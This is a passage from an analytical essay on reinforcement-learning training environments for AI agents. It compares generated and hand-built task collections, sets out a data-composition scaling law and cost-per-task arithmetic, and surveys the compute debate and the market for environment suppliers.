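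Such a search depends on which kinds of work its categories include. *Agent-World* sorts its environments into 20 broad categories, 50 narrower ones and more than 2,000 specific ones. A language model named the 50 categories, but three people then merged and revised them because the researchers worried that a model's summaries alone would be formulaic and biased. The new test tasks come from the same collection of environments. If the solver often fails at refunds, the search can detect this and lead to more practice. But like the repair process in Echoverse, it can't detect that refunds are missing from every environment.

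New documents can reveal gaps in the list of environments. A model can compare the list with a requirements document for hospital software and find, without needing a failed attempt, that no environment involves discharging a patient. Records of real use can reveal other gaps, and Barber and Denain mention that companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can build training tasks from their users' data.

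| What is missing | Where a model could find a trace | When there is no trace |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of work | industry documents, failures on outside benchmarks | nobody has described the work in a place the model searches |
| A local rule or exception | written policies, corrections by staff | staff follow the rule by habit and nobody corrects the solver |
| Failing tools, unclear requests | error messages, repeated calls, a user who writes "no, the other one" | the logs come only from software that never fails |
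| Quality that no program checks | people's edits, complaints, choices between drafts | the verifier accepts the work and nobody reads it |

Mess is probably the easiest of these to find, since a broken tool usually produces an error message and a misunderstood customer usually objects. Local exceptions are harder to find. If a solver refuses the hotel's return after 40 days, it has followed the written policy and the database looks correct. The only sign of a mistake may be an unlogged phone call from the hotel to the manager.

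Most of these traces also arise outside the generated environment. For example, SynthAPI's logs can't contain a customer's objection because SynthAPI doesn't include customers who talk. A developer therefore needs access to records of real use or to private documents before a model can search them, and many companies won't provide either for free.

The model's own omissions matter less when there is a record to work from. A model that left gift cards out of its list of a shop's functions will still recognise one when it reads a complaint that the checkout refused a gift card.

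## Whether the number of hand-built environments still matters

Because generated environments leave out some kinds of work, a developer might try to compensate by collecting as many environments as possible, hand-built ones included. But the number of environments in a collection is a poor guide to how well it trains a model. Szot and colleagues compare four generated collections on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark of function calls:

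| Training collection | Environments | Tools per environment | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 35 | 40.8 | 42.3 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 19 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | about 10 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| SynthAPI | 64 | 144 (median) | 50.5 | 55.6 |

With the smaller model, the collection with the most environments has the lowest score, and the one with the fewest has the highest. With the larger model, EnvScaler overtakes EnvFactory, and training on Agent World Model's 1,000 environments raises the score by only one point over the untrained model. The total number of tools doesn't explain the results either, since Agent World Model has about 35,000 and SynthAPI has 10,472.

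This doesn't mean that fewer environments are better. SynthAPI has 458,752 tasks, while Agent World Model has about 10,000. SynthAPI's models also learned only by imitation, whereas the other three methods combined imitation with reinforcement learning on smaller datasets. Szot and colleagues warn that, because of these differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the generator or show which method uses data more efficiently.

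They also took the rival scores from earlier papers, and such scores depend heavily on test conditions. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scores 41.3 in their table but 28.9 on the same part of BFCL in the EnvSched experiments by Yang and colleagues. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst collections in the table.

### What more apps add

Szot and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using only SynthAPI and varying the mix of apps, tasks and data. They trained 849 models of four sizes to imitate GLM-5.2, a stronger model that had up to four attempts at each task. They then tested the models on AppWorld and on new SynthAPI apps, and rescaled the results so that 0 was the untrained model's score and 1 was the best score of any trained model.

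For the 9-billion-parameter model, the best number of apps depended on the number of tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks in total, eight apps worked best, perhaps because the model could learn a few sets of tools well. With 4,096 or more tasks, 64 apps were clearly best, and models trained on eight apps levelled off at a much lower score.

Reusing an instruction with different starting databases followed a similar pattern. One database per instruction worked best up to about 500 tasks, two worked best up to about 4,000, and four worked best beyond that. Distractors, such as a red bowl in a task about a red mug, also helped most in the larger collections.

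The researchers summarised these results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's score from the composition of its training data:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ · log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ · log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A is the number of apps, S the number of databases per instruction, D the number of batches of data in each database, and T the number of instructions per app. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model size.

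The first factor is the ceiling on the score, and it rises with the number of apps, databases and batches of distractors. The second factor depends only on the number of instructions per app and approaches 1 as that number grows, so adding instructions brings the score closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise the ceiling.

### Two ways to spend 32,768 tasks

To test the law, Szot and colleagues compared two collections of the same size. One had 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each, one database per instruction and two batches of data. The other had 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and four batches of data. The totals are

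32 × 1,024 × 1 = 32,768 and 64 × 128 × 4 = 32,768.

Batches of data make a task more complex but don't increase the number of tasks. The success rates on the harder part of AppWorld were:

| Collection | 4-billion model | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 apps, 1,024 instructions, 1 database | 38.4 | 53.0 | 73.8 |
| 64 apps, 128 instructions, 4 databases | 45.0 | 56.2 | 74.1 |
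| Gain | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The gain almost disappeared in the largest model. On BFCL, which the researchers hadn't used to fit the law, the second collection did better by 3.9, 2.4 and 1.9 points.

Training the smallest model on the full dataset for four passes raised its AppWorld score from 45.0 to 66.4. The full dataset used the same 64 apps, so this much larger gain came from more tasks and longer training rather than new environments.

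The comparison also changed three things at once. Inserting the published constants for the 9-billion-parameter model (c₀ = −0.25, c₁ = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b₁ = 0.495, ν = 1.46) gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. The first two rows below are the collections the researchers tested, and the last two are hypothetical collections of the same size.

| Apps | Instructions per app | Databases per instruction | Batches of data | Ceiling | Second factor | Predicted score |
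|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 128 | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 256 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

According to the formula, nearly all of the improvement came from the extra databases and distractors. With those, 32 apps would have worked about as well as 64, though 8 would have done worse.

But the formula multiplies apps, databases and distractors together, which implies that doubling any one of them is equally useful. This can't hold without limit, because a solver trained only on a mug shop app gets no practice in cancelling a flight, even if the app has a million different databases.

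The law predicted large training runs well. The researchers fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most compute, which went up to 16 times beyond the fitted range. Its predictions for these runs were off by 0.0285 on average, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. This is good evidence that the mix of data matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of apps from that of databases.

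Szot and colleagues note that they validated the full law on only one pipeline. They repeated the comparison between more apps and more tasks per app on SimSAT, where a language model simulates the software. With up to 512 tasks, 32 apps generally did worse than 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 apps did better than 16.

The models also learned by imitation, because reinforcement learning for every setting would have cost too much. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence from reinforcement learning, where their scheduler, EnvSched, worked partly because it covered more environments, an average of 46.0 per batch of 64 tasks instead of 36.5. But EnvSched and random choice drew on the same 51 environments, so the experiment tested how to spread practice among environments rather than how many to build.

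The number of distinct environments therefore still matters, but these experiments give no reason to think people have to write them, since a model generated every environment. In the SPADE experiments, training on a fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 worked as well as training on 400 hand-built environments.

### How much better a hand-built task has to be

Hand-built tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. Barber and Denain's interviewees also mentioned $20,000 for a few especially complex programming tasks, and two founders said that exclusive rights multiply a price by four or five. The software that tasks run in can add to the price of each task, by $600 if a replica of Slack costs $300,000 and supports 500 tasks.

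A generated task can cost less than a dollar, but a developer also pays for the compute to train on it. Suppose a task costs c to obtain and K in compute, and improves the model by u. A budget B then pays for B/(c + K) tasks and an improvement of u·B/(c + K). Hand-built tasks are the better purchase if

u(hand-built) / u(generated) > (c(hand-built) + K) / (c(generated) + K).

The table shows how many times as useful a hand-built task has to be as a generated task that costs $1.

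| Compute per task | Hand-built task for $200 | for $1,000 | for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| $480 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| $2,400 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

To justify its price, a $1,000 task has to be about 11 times as useful as a $1 task if training on each uses $100 of compute, but only about 1.4 times as useful if training uses $2,400. Automation also saves a smaller share of the total cost when training uses more compute. Replacing a $1,000 task with an equally good $1 task reduces the total by 91 per cent with $100 of compute, but by only 29 per cent with $2,400.

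The calculation assumes that a developer spends full compute on every task, even a bad one, but a developer can often drop a task after a few attempts. At $2,400 for 320 attempts, eight attempts cost $60. If half the generated tasks are impossible and the developer drops each after eight failures, every usable task costs an extra $61, and the required ratio hardly changes. The developer would also lose some tasks with a low success rate, but these are cheap to replace.

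Developers may not be able to tell from the solver's results that a task's verifier accepts wrong answers, because the rewards can look normal. Training on such a task can make the model worse, and adding more cheap copies of it wouldn't compensate. The case for expensive tasks is therefore strongest where developers can't detect bad tasks from the solver's results.

### The dispute over compute

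The figure of $2,400 comes from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started with attempts of about 100,000 tokens, which they considered typical of advanced tasks in August 2025. They expected the length to grow fivefold within a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the price to customers of xAI's model Grok 4, because a developer could sell the same computing capacity instead of using it for training. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs

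500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task.

They then assumed that a developer uses each task in five runs, which gives $2,400. This figure was a forecast, though Barber and Denain cite it as an estimate of what developers spend. The same calculation with 100,000 tokens gives $480 for all five runs.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He put the compute for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. When a commenter called jsd pointed him to the Mechanize essay, Greenblatt agreed with its direction but thought it overstated what developers would spend on the average environment within a year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

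The two estimates assume similar numbers of attempts, so they differ mainly in the cost of a single attempt, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's forecast. That may be too high for an average task, because the price customers pay for tokens includes a profit margin and many training tasks are short. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes attempts of thousands or even millions of tokens. At Grok 4's price, 64 attempts cost $4.80 if each uses 5,000 tokens and $1,920 if each uses two million.

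A reader objected on Redwood Research's blog that Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100. The reader assumed 100 training steps with about 100 attempts each, or about 10,000 attempts in total. But that total is for an entire run, and it applies to a single task only if the solver practises that task at every step.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, each of 200 steps used 64 tasks from a pool of 2,550, with eight attempts at each task. Over all the steps, each task was attempted about 40 times on average. An attempt could have at most 32,000 tokens, so even at Grok 4's price, the attempts at an average task would have cost no more than about $19.

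Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools and computing capacity for reinforcement learning, offers another example. Its *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes training the model GLM-4.5-Air on programming tasks for two days on six nodes of H200 chips, or about 2,300 chip-hours at the usual eight chips per node. Even if the run had used only 1,000 of the 17,202 available tasks, each would have taken about 2.3 chip-hours, or about $7 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour.

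The largest models cost much more to run, and their tasks can last for hours, so neither example disproves Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for the most demanding training. But the examples suggest that this figure is far too high for many ordinary tasks, and for those a hand-built task has to be many times as useful as a generated one to justify its price.

### Who expects models to take over the work

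Erdil and colleagues argue that compute and task quality are complements, so spending a lot on one and little on the other wastes most of the money. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. They also expected laboratories to move away from procedural generation and cheap contract work, towards full-time experts who build up context over months and make each task individually. Mechanize would profit from this shift, and the essay ends with an invitation for software engineers to apply for jobs there.

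The argument is right about quality, but it doesn't show that quality requires human labour. Erdil and colleagues assume that automated tasks are less varied and have weaker rewards. If a model could write a task as good as an expert's for $1, training on it wouldn't waste compute.

Other sellers also stress quality. Chakra's *rl environments are worthless* argues that a replica of the delivery service DoorDash has no value to a lab without realistic data and good tasks. Halluminate sells environments for financial work, and its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said their complexity has to double every six to eight months for them to remain useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). That would be a 2.8- to 4-fold increase per year.

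Wu's estimate gives customers a reason to keep buying, but it is consistent with how tasks lose value as a solver improves. If it is right, even a large collection of old hand-built environments is worth little, and how quickly a developer can produce harder ones matters more. Models could have an advantage here if the harder environments they produce still work.

Greenblatt, who doesn't sell environments, expects gradual change as models get better at building them, because models will help people build mediocre environments long before they can build excellent ones alone. His essay responds to the idea that AI progress will suddenly accelerate once developers obtain good environments. In one version of this idea, models will soon reach a threshold at which they can build high-quality environments for themselves.

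He estimated that engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80 per cent reliability to do the same. In 2025, he tentatively guessed that models would reach that level in about three years. Since then, SynthAPI and Agent World Model have generated whole apps from people's prompts, but the bugs in such apps fit his description of mediocre environments better than his description of excellent ones.

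Greenblatt's readers disagreed with him in opposite directions. One on Redwood Research's blog asked why he didn't give automation more weight, since models that build their own training environments could speed up their own improvement. He accepts that this feedback is possible but expects it to grow slowly. Another reader, commenting under the essay itself, thought that developers could already automate collecting tool servers and training on them, but that this "doesn't unlock massive value".

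A third person asked Greenblatt what kind of environment he meant, because Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could perhaps already generate video-game worlds more cheaply than a programmer. Greenblatt replied that he mainly meant programming environments, where he doubted that Genie mattered. The disagreement is partly about what people count as an environment. A model may generate a playable world long before it can generate a simulated office with consistent records and a reliable test of success.

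Laboratories have an incentive to automate because they would avoid paying their suppliers' profit margins and managing contractors. The technical reports behind GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 describe automated construction on a large scale. The evidence for American laboratories is mostly second-hand. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, expect them to use pipelines that turn past code changes into programming tasks and add artificial bugs. One public pipeline of this kind produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 code changes.

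Kourabi and Patel see great potential in scoring criteria written by models, but say that laboratories still mainly use data from people. OpenAI is building its own team for human data, which would let it avoid paying suppliers' margins. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing "substantially more" of the work in-house. A laboratory can therefore buy less from suppliers without replacing any human labour.

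### What developers still buy

Purchases of environments remained large in late 2026. According to Wu, four of the five leading American laboratories with closed models pay Halluminate, whose annualised revenue is in the mid-eight figures. The company has nine employees, but it also uses a network of experts and its own methods of generating data, so its revenue doesn't show how much of the product people make by hand.

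Mercor, which supplies model developers with experts, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, up 70 per cent. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

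Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so they received roughly $400 million in six months. This is strong evidence that developers still pay for human work, but the figure covers all of Mercor's services, including rating model answers. Mercor did not buy Deeptune, a company that designs environments, until July.

Mercor's chief executive argues that demand for specialised human knowledge grows as models improve. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. The salary figure excludes payments to contractors, but even a company that sells human expertise evidently relies heavily on models.

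Estimates of spending on environments alone vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of programming and computer-use environments, and expects laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If spending started at $50 million, it would reach $150 million to $250 million. Wing VC invests in this market, and Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, names it among the backers of an environment company.

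Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* puts sales to the six largest at roughly half a billion dollars a year. That total includes environments, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for them. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as customers.

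Model developers also appear to be buying data more cautiously. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that they now calculate the return on purchased data, test what happens when they leave it out, and blacklist suppliers of messy data. It puts the price of one record of a user's actions at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work process at around 10,000 yuan. These records are raw material for tasks, not finished tasks, so their prices don't confirm Mechanize's forecast of a few thousand dollars per task.

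Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that the suppliers have any lasting advantage over competitors. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic, which works with more than a dozen of them, deliberately encourages competition to drive prices down. If that succeeds, cheaper hand-built environments would reduce the benefit of automation.

It is also unclear how much of this material people make by hand. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a buyer can be sure that contractors aren't "just using LLMs". Huxiu mentions reports of suppliers who have experts vouch for synthetic data. A count of "hand-built" tasks may therefore include many that a model wrote and a person approved.

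### An open pool of 365,000 tasks

Developers can now download large numbers of tasks instead of buying them. Prime Intellect's July 2026 release brings together 23 public collections containing about 365,000 tasks. At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 each, that many hand-built tasks would cost between $73 million and $730 million.

| Field | Tasks | Largest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | about 198,000 | SWE-smith, with 83,519 tasks |
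| Command line | about 28,600 | TMax, with 14,600 |
| Web and document search | about 137,600 | PaperSearchQA, with 59,907 |

Prime Intellect calls these "environments" in its headline, although many tasks, such as SWE-smith's, share the same software. Other programming collections use real changes that programmers made, and one command-line collection consists of tasks that language models made from questions on the forum Stack Overflow. Some of the smaller collections are benchmarks, which developers normally keep for testing.

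Prime Intellect checked several of the programming collections much as SynthAPI filters its tasks, by requiring the tests to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the reference repair. It repeated failed runs up to ten times to identify tests with unstable results.

| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego (real bugs) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
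| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The total of 365,000 counts all the tasks from Multi-SWE and all 32,079 from SWE-rebench V2, including more than 28,000 that Prime Intellect's own cleaned versions leave out. Prime Intellect acknowledges that its checks can't detect tests that reject correct repairs for differing from the reference. It is working on a judge that would recognise such repairs.

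The pool makes it hard to argue that developers need thousands more hand-built programming tasks of the same kind. It is much less useful for training a model to do office work, which none of its three fields covers. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company and NVIDIA built 2,500 verified tasks to train a Nemotron model on long business workflows. That is less than 1 per cent of the size of the open pool, but the pool contained no tasks that could replace them.
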